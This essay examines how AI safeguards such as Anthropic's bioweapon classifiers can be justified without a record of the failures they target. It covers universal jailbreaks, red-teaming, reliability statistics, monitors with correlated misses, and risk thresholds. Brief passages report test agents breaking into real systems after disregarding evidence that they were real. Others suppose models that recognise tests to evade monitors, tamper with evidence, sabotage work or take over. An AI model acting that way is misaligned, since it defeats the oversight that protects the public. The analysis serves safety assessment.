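# Justifying AI safety measures that no historical record can validate

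## Why some AI safeguards have no record to test them against

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to prevent a harmful failure or limit its damage, from a content filter to a pause in training. The event a safeguard exists to prevent is its target failure. Many target failures are common. Chatbots, for example, invent legal citations often enough that a developer can count the errors before and after a fix. Other safeguards are aimed at events that have never happened, such as a mass-casualty attack planned with a chatbot's help or a takeover by AI systems pursuing their own goals. With no such events to count, a company that adopts one of these safeguards, or a government that demands one, has to justify it in some other way.

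Filters that stop a chatbot from helping someone make a biological weapon are one example. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, runs such filters on its more capable models. The filters are smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that read the user's messages and the chatbot's replies in real time and block dangerous material. When a classifier is triggered on Claude Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 5, a model with weaker biology skills, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

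The filters are based on a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a given harm could come about. In its February 2026 Risk Report, a public assessment of catastrophic risk from its models, Anthropic describes a non-expert who works for months and needs the model's guidance on dozens of questions. A trick that gets past the filters once would not help such a person much, so the company worries most about "universal jailbreaks", which work on question after question without making the answers worse.

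If years pass without an attack, the record will look the same under three different explanations. The filters may have turned attackers away. The threat may have been unreal, because a lack of chatbot advice was never what held attackers back. Or a capable attacker may exist who has not tried yet.

A lapse at Anthropic shows that a period without detected misuse may not settle whether a safeguard is needed. The company's bioweapon filters did not run for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Roughly 50,000 people had access, all vetted by outside vendors. Anthropic later used another model to search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from red-teaming, that is, invited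 attempts to defeat a safeguard. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This could mean that the filters had been guarding against nobody, but it could also reflect who had access, since people hired to grade chatbot replies may be a poor sample of those who might want a weapon.

Counts of blocked requests are limited evidence that a safeguard works, because a block does not prove that anyone was planning an attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One case, described in Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, began when a classifier flagged a request to write a grant proposal for gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus. Such research gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities.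 Vaccine research can look much like work on a weapon, and Anthropic says that it erred on the side of caution. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* points out that Anthropic did not name the researchers or institutions it had blocked, so outsiders can hardly check what they intended.

Tens of thousands of people die on American roads every year, so researchers have enough crashes to test seat belts by comparing belted with unbelted occupants, even two people in the same car in the same crash. Aircraft parts fail less often, but airlines fly so many hours that manufacturers can log the cracks and worn bearings and set replacement intervals from them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis by more than 100 experts, contrasts mature safety-critical industries, which often have to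 meet measurable reliability thresholds, with AI, where computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

### What a justification has to show

A historical record would show together that the threat is real, that the safeguard reduces it, and that the reduction outweighs the safeguard's drawbacks. Without a record, each claim needs its own evidence, and a strong case for one does not support the others.

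Much of the evidence that bioweapon filters address a real threat comes from tests of what models can do. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Anthropic ran a controlled trial in which participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63% on average, against 25% for those who had only the internet. This gain from using a model, called uplift, was about two and a half times. Yet every participant still made critical errors, and producing a working weapon takes much more than a written plan. Experts disagree about how much depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn in the laboratory, and some think the need for equipment and regulated materials would stop most novices anyway.

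Intent is harder to measure than ability. According to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026), a Wall Street Journal investigation found that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make and use biological weapons and poisons, and had received detailed, workable answers. This shows that a fair number of users were curious, but nobody knows how many of them meant harm.

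A filter can be very hard to beat and still barely reduce the overall danger, because attackers can go elsewhere, for instance to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and whose safeguards users can strip out. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and since May 2025 more than 100 hackers a month, on average, have tried to get answers to eight forbidden biology questions. Their results show how hard the filters are to beat, but they are much weaker evidence of how many attackers would give up when they met a filter.

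Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. It said the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier, which in its tests cut the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model by about 85%. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so professional biologists and drug developers cannot yet use Fable 5 for their work, and nobody knows what discoveries the delay has prevented.

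The filter's inconvenience has to be weighed against the risk of a pandemic. Anthropic quotes estimates that Covid-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths and cost the world economy $13.8 trillion in output. A small reduction in the chance of a loss that size would justify a great deal of inconvenience. But the size of the loss doesn't show that the threat is real or that the filter works, and if either claim is false, the filter doesn't reduce the risk.

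### How bare the record is

Some AI safeguards target failures that have no historical record. The clearest example is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely difficult. Bengio and colleagues describe these scenarios as hypothesised. Some experts find them implausible, while others think they are likely enough to deserve attention because the outcome could be so severe.

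For other failures that safeguards target, the record contains only near misses, events that completed some but not all of the steps towards the failure. Large-scale damage by an AI agent acting on its own is one such failure. Near misses occurred in 2026, when agents under test broke into real systems on the internet, in Anthropic's case after disregarding evidence that the systems were real.

Terrorism with toxins has a record of small cases. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, notes that no toxin plot since the late 1970s has caused mass casualties, because the plotters generally produced crude preparations of very low purity. In November 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat uncovered another plot, in which a doctor had allegedly tried to make ricin in an apartment.

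Whether bioweapon filters have a record to test them against depends on how one words the failure they target. There are decades of small precedents for "a terrorist uses a biological agent or toxin," but none for "a novice starts a pandemic with a chatbot's help." The wording matters because it is easy to cite old plots to show that the threat is real, then plead novelty when someone asks for data. The failure of those plots is also less reassuring than it seems, because they failed largely for lack of skill, which a capable chatbot might supply.

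### The evidence dilemma

AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly, which leaves policymakers with what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act early, they may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

In biology, for example, evidence about AI risks arrives slowly. Testing how much a model helps with real weapons work, or publishing the results, may break national security laws or the treaties that ban such weapons, so researchers test harmless tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Governments classify much of the relevant data, and developers keep much of the rest private. By the time a study appears, companies have often replaced the models it tested. Legislation is even slower, since a major law typically takes years while the best systems improve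 from month to month.

People easily underrate the danger of acting too early when the feared event is terrible. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal published at West Point, notes that the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members. A chatbot filter is far less harmful and expensive than a war, but imposing a burdensome one against a threat that nobody has established would be the same type of mistake.

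In 2025, the leading developers added safeguards before they had conclusive evidence that the safeguards were needed. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI did so as a precaution, while acknowledging that it lacked "definitive evidence". Anthropic acted because it could not rule out that further testing would show that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind added protections after a model triggered one of its early-warning alerts. Being unable to rule out a danger is a weak reason on its own, because a company with poor tests can't rule out anything. It is a stronger reason when the tests are good and the results are close to the threshold. In Anthropic's trial, the uplift was 2.53 times, against a threshold of 2.8.

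Waiting eventually settles most policy questions, but for a failure with no record, the only conclusive proof of the threat would be the attack itself. Meanwhile, evidence of the filters' drawbacks appears within days, from every biologist whose question is blocked. A safeguard of this sort therefore accumulates visible drawbacks and almost no visible benefits, however well it works. The problem is less serious if the measure is easy to undo. Anthropic loosened its classifier after several weeks of work, whereas a legislature that had written the same restriction into law might have needed years.

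### Kinds of justification, and who has to be convinced

An argument-based justification proceeds step by step from a threat model to the conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable. Its most developed form is the safety case. Such an argument can cover events that have never happened, but it fails if any necessary step is wrong or if it omits a route to the harm.

An empirical justification relies on measurements of proxies for the target failure, such as uplift trials, red-teaming results and near misses. Others can check the resulting numbers, but someone still has to argue that the proxies resemble the actual failure.

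A safeguard can be justified in the same way as insurance, by comparing its cost with the uncertain loss it is expected to prevent. Someone must be prepared to defend a probability of the failure, or at least a range, but need not prove that the failure will happen.

Precaution is a rule for deciding what to do when all three fall short. It permits or requires protection before anyone has proved a threat of serious harm, but it adds no evidence about the threat.

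In practice, developers combine precaution with risk assessment. Anthropic called its 2025 bioweapon protections "a precautionary decision", for example, but used capability tests and a threat model to reach it.

Which kind of justification persuades depends on the audience. The people in the company who decide on a release need to know whether the safeguard is good enough to go ahead. A regulator that imposes the same duty on every developer, including those who object, needs grounds it can defend and owes the public an account of the costs. An insurer needs to set a price and cares about the losses it would have to pay for, which may be a small part of the damage from a pandemic.

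External reviewers look for flaws in a developer's safety argument and evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but thought the argument missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require frontier developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, engage external evaluators, disclose results and incidents, and answer to the government.

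The public has the most at stake but the least information about whether the filters work. Bengio and colleagues note that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, which weakens a company's incentive to prevent them. Some information that would let outsiders judge the filters could also help an attacker, so Anthropic redacts parts of its Risk Report. In the February edition, Anthropic rated its models' contribution to catastrophic chemical and biological risk as "very low but not negligible". That assessment had not considered the contractor platforms, which were running without filters at the time. The Next Web reports that the company revised the rating to "low" in August. No reader of the February report could have spotted the gap, and Anthropic's own reviewers would have struggled to, because the setting that switched off the filters had also switched off the logs.

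## What can be learned from the absence of failures

A safeguard that has never visibly failed still has a record of the tests it has passed, or of the years without the failure it is meant to prevent. Statisticians can use this record to calculate an upper limit on how often failures occur. The limit is often useful for everyday failures, but for catastrophes it is so high that it rules out very little.

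### The rule of three

Suppose a safeguard fails every test with the same unknown probability, p, and the tests are independent, so one result does not affect the next. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p, so the chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any failure rate that would make n straight passes less than 5% likely, so the highest rate they do not reject satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the highest rate not rejected is about 3/n.

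If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. A medical article, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, traces the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and urges surgeons to learn it. If none of a surgeon's first 30 patients has a certain complication from a new operation, this shows only that the complication rate is probably below 10%.

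A bioweapon filter that blocks all 3,000 dangerous requests in a test could still miss 0.1% of dangerous requests in use, or 1,000 in every million. Only dangerous requests test the filter, so handling a billion homework questions would not show how often it misses dangerous ones.

The same reasoning applies to time. If catastrophes strike at random, at an average rate of r a year, the chance of t years without one is e^(−rt), and the 95% upper bound on r is about 3/t. Three years without a catastrophe are therefore consistent with a rate as high as one a year. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. The true rate may be far lower than the bound, or even zero, but the absence of catastrophes alone cannot establish that.

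Aerospace engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. A tester running one copy of software that just met this requirement would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

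They did find an exception for systems that act rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a month in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait shrinks to 16 days. A chatbot filter is somewhat similar, because a developer can run many test prompts through it quickly. But someone also has to decide whether each result was right. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the "oracle", the method for telling a pass from a failure. For a bioweapon filter, the oracle has to determine whether an answer would really help someone make a weapon. There is no fast test for the catastrophe itself, because nobody can run many copies of the world to see how often one occurs.

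### Starting from a prior belief

The rule of three uses only the test results. Bayesian statistics also uses what the assessor knew before the tests began. The assessor expresses that knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with the results.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an assessor who began with no knowledge of a system's failure rate could conclude from a run without failures. They represented this ignorance by treating every failure rate as equally likely beforehand. After x hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another y hours is then x/(x + y), so the system has only even odds of surviving another x hours. By this formula, three years without a catastrophe would give a 75% chance of getting through a fourth, but only a 9% chance of getting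 through another thirty.

However, no single prior is the correct way to represent ignorance. Another standard prior would put the chance of x more hours without a failure at 71% instead of 50%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, point out that such priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when there have been no failures. They think a prior should candidly reflect all the available information rather than be conservative.

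That advice is sensible if the information is good, but the conclusion can easily come entirely from a strong prior. Littlewood and Strigini imagined an assessor who has seen a system run for a thousand hours without failing and wants to be 50% confident that it will run for a million. In one of their examples, the assessor reaches 50% only by starting at 46%, so the test added four percentage points. Anyone who is very confident after a modest test must have been nearly as confident before it.

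### Using engineering evidence

Regulators nevertheless certify aircraft software to standards that no feasible test could confirm. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed an explanation of why this can be reasonable. By examining the requirements, the design and the code, engineers gain some confidence, c, that the software contains no dangerous fault at all. Fault-free software never fails. If the software does have a fault, let q be its chance of failing on any one flight. The chance of n flights without a failure is then:

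c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks as the number of flights grows, while the first stays constant. If c is 99%, the chance of a failure-free lifetime is at least 99%, however many flights that lifetime includes.

The software's true failure rate is unknown, and a critic could object to any prior for it. Salako and Muhammad (2025) describe a way around this problem, called conservative Bayesian inference, in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the most pessimistic result. For example, suppose engineers are 95% confident that some software is fault-free, and it has completed 1,000 flights without failure. Even under the most pessimistic of these priors, it has about a 96% chance of completing 10,000 more.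 An assessor who started from ignorance would put that chance at 9% after the same 1,000 flights.

Almost all of that 96% comes from the engineers' 95%, so the method is only as reliable as their reasons for that figure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, doubt that anyone can supply such reasons for current AI. Developers train a model on examples and do not understand its inner workings well enough to argue that it has no dangerous faults. A trained classifier will almost certainly misjudge some requests, which makes c practically zero and removes the floor. Bloomfield and Rushby would rather surround a model with simpler guards that engineers can analyse. For example, conservative Bayesian inference might well support a claim about a switch that cuts off a model's network access, even if it could not support one about the model's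 goals.

Prior confidence can also justify a gradual release. Bloomfield and Rushby describe bootstrapping, in which a manufacturer seeks confidence only for the next period of use. A new aircraft type may need 100,000 safe hours in its first year, when few are flying. Given 95% prior confidence, about 10,000 failure-free test hours are enough to support that prediction. A first year without failures then supports a prediction for a larger fleet in the second. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reports that researchers have adapted the idea to self-driving cars by tying each stage of deployment to a worst-case estimate of failure-free operation.

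The safety engineer Koopman objects that bootstrapping exposes early adopters to greater risk. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that it does, but consider this ethical as long as the initial risk is tolerable. The objection is stronger for AI models that might help cause a pandemic, because most of the victims would never have used the model, whereas the first passengers on a new aircraft choose to board it.

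### When silence is evidence

All of these calculations assume that if a failure occurred, somebody would notice. With hidden hazards, that is often the weakest assumption.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability it does not show in ordinary use. A monitor never raises a false alarm and has an 80% chance of revealing the ability if it exists. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the ability and the monitor would expose 80 of them. Of the 920 models it did not flag, 20 would have the ability, or 2.2%. A monitor with only a 20% chance of revealing the ability would leave 80 dangerous models among 980 unflagged ones, or 8.2%. Both monitors would report "nothing found" for the models they did not flag, but the weaker monitor's report should hardly change the assessor's estimate.

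Assurances based on a search that found nothing, such as Anthropic's claim that its models lack strong covert capabilities, depend on how likely the search was to find a problem if one existed. Adding more monitors helps only if they miss different things. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a problem exists, and each of ten monitors has a 20% chance of detecting it. If the monitors are independent and none detects anything, the chance that the problem exists falls to about 1.2%. If they always succeed or fail together, it falls only to about 8.2%, the same as with one monitor. A model that could recognise a test and behave well during it might evade all ten in the same way.

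The absence of reported misuse on Anthropic's contractor platforms was almost worthless as evidence until the company searched the conversations. How much the search added depends on whether the model doing it would have recognised an attacker careful enough to split a project into innocent-looking questions.

The absence of a failure also means little before that failure has become possible. For decades AI systems were far too weak to attempt a takeover, so the lack of one in those years is no evidence about the systems of 2026. Likewise, the relevant record for a chatbot that can help a novice make a weapon begins when it acquires that ability. If making the weapon takes a novice many months, there might be no attack in the first year even if the threat were real.

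### Related failures, new models and adaptive attackers

The rule of three applies only to independent trials, and tests of AI safeguards are seldom independent. Suppose a filter misses 0.1% of dangerous questions. If the misses were unrelated, an attacker would have a one-in-a-million chance of getting answers to two particular questions, and practically no chance with the dozens that a weapon might require. But a single universal jailbreak would get the attacker all the answers. The strength of the evidence against such an attack therefore depends on how many different attack methods the testers have tried. If 3,000 test prompts use only 30 methods, the record is closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, and the bound on the share of methods that work is about 10%.

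Related failures also weaken the case for using several safeguards together. Two filters that each miss one attack in a thousand will together miss one in a million only if their failures are independent. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) examines the same assumption in aircraft software, where engineers run three separately written programs and let them vote. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. If the true rate of joint failure were one in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely still show no joint failures, and engineers who assumed independence would believe their system to be over 300 times safer than it was. An experiment described in the paper suggests that this worry is realistic.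 Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

A clean record can become less reassuring as it grows if the assessor doubts that the test results are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models an assessor who wants to show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, but who suspects that successes may come in runs. At first, each clean test raises the assessor's worst-case confidence, but eventually further clean tests lower it, because a very long run of successes begins to suggest that the tests are too easy or that the test oracle is missing failures. In some cases, a few failures would leave the assessor more confident than none. Similarly, if a red team never breaks a filter, an assessor should consider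 that the red team may not be very good, as well as that the filter may be excellent.

Salako and Zhao found that confidence does not decline in this way when the system might be fault-free, though it still levels off below certainty. With 70% prior confidence that a system is fault-free and a 10% suspicion that successes come in runs, their formula limits confidence to about 87.5%, however long testing continues. Exceeding that limit would require another kind of evidence.

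AI developers also replace or retrain their models every few months, and the old model's record may not hold for the new one. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about ordinary software, where fixing one fault can introduce a worse one. An old record can still help if there is good reason to think the new system is no worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers self-driving cars that move to a new setting. After 200 failure-free trials there, the worst-case confidence that the failure rate is acceptable is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free trials from the old setting raises it to about 89.9%, given 90% confidence in the link between the two settings. Further trials from the old setting add almost nothing, because the doubt about that link remains.

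It is hard to claim that a new AI model is no worse than its predecessor, since developers release new models largely because they can do more. A gain in biological skill that helps drug researchers may also help an attacker. Filters present a similar problem. Anthropic's retrained biology classifier lets through more requests by design, and the earlier version's record can't show that the new one is equally good at catching the dangerous ones.

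Attackers also undermine the calculations because they do not send requests at random. A test can predict performance only if its cases resemble those that will come up in use. A flaw that affects one prompt in a million hardly matters if users come across it by chance, but an attacker can search for that prompt, use it repeatedly and share it. The failure rate could then jump from nearly zero to nearly 100% for everyone who has the prompt, without any change in the filter. Nobody could predict that jump from a year without failures before the flaw was found.

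### Disasters that leave no survivors

Some failures could never appear in a historical record, because nobody would be left to keep it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes the past look safer than it was. In their example, a catastrophe such as a giant volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of occurring in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Among the worlds that still have people in them, only one in eleven has had the eruption. Survivors who judged by their own history would therefore put its probability at about 9% instead of 50%. The authors think historical estimates deserve no confidence at all for a disaster that would certainly kill everyone.

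In a well-known argument for the safety of particle colliders, the physicists Hut and Rees reasoned that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years with more energy than any collider could produce, so a collider is unlikely to set off a disaster that the rays have not. Ćirković and colleagues object that observers would find themselves on a surviving planet however rare such planets were.

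Thomas (2024) rejects this reasoning in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. Humanity's long survival is more likely if the rate of fatal disasters is low, and is therefore evidence that it is low. People who believe in the shadow sometimes compare the historical record to a fishing net with six-inch holes, which catches no small fish however many are in the pond. Thomas answers that the size of the holes normally doesn't depend on the number of small fish, whereas humanity's survival depends heavily on the rate of fatal disasters. Among worlds that have survived, the record does tend to understate the danger, but in Thomas's analysis this effect and the evidence from survival cancel out, so the observed rate is a fair guide, as it is for someone estimating the bias of a coin from a long series of tosses.

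An online essay, *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, reaches a similar conclusion about the Cold War. Suppose the risk of nuclear extinction was equally likely to be high, with a 1% chance of survival, or low, with a 90% chance. Having survived, we should lower the probability that the risk was high from 50% to about 1.1%.

Thomas's argument seems stronger, since it counts survival itself as evidence instead of taking it as given. But the dispute matters little for most AI safeguards, because a chatbot-assisted attack that killed millions would leave billions of people to record it. The anthropic shadow could matter for an AI takeover that killed everyone. Even then, AI systems might have been capable of a takeover for at most a few years, compared with 4.5 billion years of cosmic rays. Even if Thomas is right and survival counts in full, three years of it are consistent with a rate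 of up to one catastrophe a year.

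## Stating what the safeguard must achieve and how strongly it must be shown

Because a record without catastrophes proves little, a developer has to rely on other evidence. That evidence is easy to misuse if nobody has decided beforehand what would count as success. A company that tests its filter first and picks the standard afterwards can nearly always find one that the filter meets.

The developer should begin by stating the harm the safeguard must prevent and the size of that harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on its models' most dangerous abilities, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The size matters because a filter that is good enough against a poisoning that would kill five people may not be good enough against a pandemic.

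Next, the developer has to describe the threat model and identify the step that the safeguard blocks. OpenAI's tests divide the making of a biological weapon into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. A filter can withhold advice at any of these stages, but it cannot stop anyone from buying equipment or releasing a pathogen they already have. The developer therefore has to explain why an attacker could not proceed without the advice, because blocking it achieves nothing if a textbook would do just as well.

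The two remaining decisions are how much risk is tolerable once the safeguard is in place (the residual risk) and who has the burden of proof, meaning who loses the argument if the evidence is inconclusive.

The claim "our filters make the model safe" settles none of this. For Anthropic's bioweapon filters, a testable version might read as follows, with made-up figures:

> A person with a science degree but no weapons training, using the model through any product or contractor platform, will get usable answers to fewer than 5% of the questions that experts list as essential to making a pandemic pathogen. Fifty skilled red-teamers with 100 hours each will not find a jailbreak that works on more than half of these questions. If one appears later, the company will detect and fix it within a week.

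A critic could prove this wrong with a set of transcripts, or with a jailbreak that had worked for a month. The words "or contractor platform" would also have made Anthropic's eleven-month lapse a clear breach.

Even if all of it is true, an attack could still be likely. The developer would need a further claim, for example that the model has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a pandemic. No test can check that directly, since the chance depends on how many people want to start a pandemic and what they could use besides the model.

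### How much risk is tolerable

Some industries have a numerical safety target. In aviation, a catastrophic failure should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026). The US Federal Aviation Administration sets this limit, so manufacturers cannot choose their own.

Nuclear engineers estimate how often an accident is likely to damage a reactor's core (the core-damage frequency). Such accidents are too rare to count, so engineers break them down into component failures and human errors, estimate the probability of each, and combine the results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a 1975 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The method works because engineers know in advance most of the ways a reactor can fail and have records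 of how often pumps and valves break.

British nuclear regulation combines numerical risk thresholds with a duty to keep reducing risk. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public is intolerable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these thresholds, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the next one would cost far more than the risk reduction is worth.

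ALARP is attractive for AI because a reviewer can often spot a missing safeguard without knowing the overall risk. Nobody could say how likely an attack from Anthropic's contractor platforms was, but the company already had the filters and ran them elsewhere. Unless there was an unusual obstacle to switching them on, the risk was higher than it needed to be. However, even an enormous risk would pass ALARP if no practicable safeguard existed. The British system therefore also has an upper limit on risk, but setting one for AI brings back the problem of estimating the risk.

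AI developers mostly use qualitative standards. OpenAI, for example, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A company can apply such a standard immediately, even to dangers that nobody knows how to quantify. But two reviewers can disagree about whether the same evidence is sufficient and have no way to settle the matter. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers generally define capability thresholds instead of acceptable levels of risk. These thresholds do not specify how much risk may remain once stronger safeguards are in place.

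### Proposals for numerical thresholds in AI

Several researchers want developers to put a number on the risk they will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 8% for defining its risk tolerance, because it had described only dangerous capabilities. The assessment recommends that the developer state the maximum risk it will accept in each domain, ideally as a probability and a severity, such as lives lost or economic damage.

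Jackson and colleagues compare two methods of producing such figures. In one, analysts break an attack scenario into the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success at each step, and the damage. They first estimate these values for attackers without AI, then ask experts how much a model with given test scores would change them.

Suppose ten groups a year attempt an attack that has four steps, and each group has a 10% chance of completing each step. The expected number of successful attacks is 10 × 0.1⁴ = 0.001 a year, or one every thousand years. If an AI model raises the chance of success to 30% at two of the steps, the rate becomes nine times as high. Researchers have built nine risk models of this sort for cyberattacks.

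The other method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which each cause's probability depends on the causes leading to it. The diagram can also include defences. The network gives the probability that total harm will exceed a chosen limit, and a high enough probability could trigger an audit or a pause.

One argument against numerical thresholds is that errors multiply when estimates are combined. If the experts' estimates in the example were three times too low at all four steps, the final figure would be 81 times too low. Most current models also assume that the estimates are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. Checking this assumption is laborious because a model with ten estimates has 45 pairs that might be related. A general-purpose AI system can also fail in ways that nobody thought to include in the model, whereas a reactor's possible failures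 are fairly well known.

Cyberattacks, unlike loss of control, happen often enough to provide some data. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a numerical score can make an uncertain estimate look more precise than it is.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, argue that developers should publish numerical risk estimates. Their essay, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviews company policies from 2023 to 2025, which have since been replaced, and finds that none stated an acceptable level of residual risk. They respond to the objection that critics would call any published number wrong by saying that this is largely the reason to publish, since people can criticise a number only if they can see it. A developer that understands a risk poorly should give a wide range.

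This is a good argument for publishing estimates but a weaker one for using them as a pass mark. If the tolerable risk is 1 in 10,000 and the estimate runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, the estimate cannot settle whether to release the model until someone chooses which end of the range to use. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to leave a safety margin for such uncertainty, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often don't.

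### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on July 8, 2026 sets out four levels of ability or use at which any leading developer "should make a strong argument" that its systems are safe.

| What the AI can do | What the argument has to show |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon | Individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the model or by stealing it |
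| Stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons that could do as much damage as Covid-19 | The same is true of attackers in general, including well-funded teams |
| Carry out sabotage in a high-stakes setting, if it had the wrong goals | AI systems will not commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, especially in AI | Neither state-backed users nor malicious insiders will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and the models are unlikely to cause one themselves |

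The standard allows small failures. To meet the requirement on known weapons, a developer would probably have to show that its safeguards are hard to bypass "reliably, sustainably", so a trick that works once would not refute the argument. The argument about sabotage can rest at first on the model being too weak to commit it. As models improve, that argument will need other support, such as monitoring, restricted access and evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive people. Once AI can automate research, the developer must also consider whether the AI has tampered with the evidence.

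Anthropic does not define "strong" or "significantly". It acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and says the best solution would probably be for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide this for its own models. The four requirements are recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. It expects to meet the requirements on known weapons and sabotage, but does not guarantee it.

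OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological agent without human help.

In cybersecurity, a High model can, among other things, automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, while a Critical model can independently find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems. In the third area, AI self-improvement, a High model is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant, and a Critical model can fully automate AI research.

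Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI's guideline is to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. An internal advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. An online commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the sections on safeguards generally do not state a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

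### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the danger a developer's models still pose with its safeguards in place. Marginal risk is the danger those models add, given what everyone else is doing. If an attacker could get the same help from another company's chatbot, a model may pose high absolute risk but almost no marginal risk.

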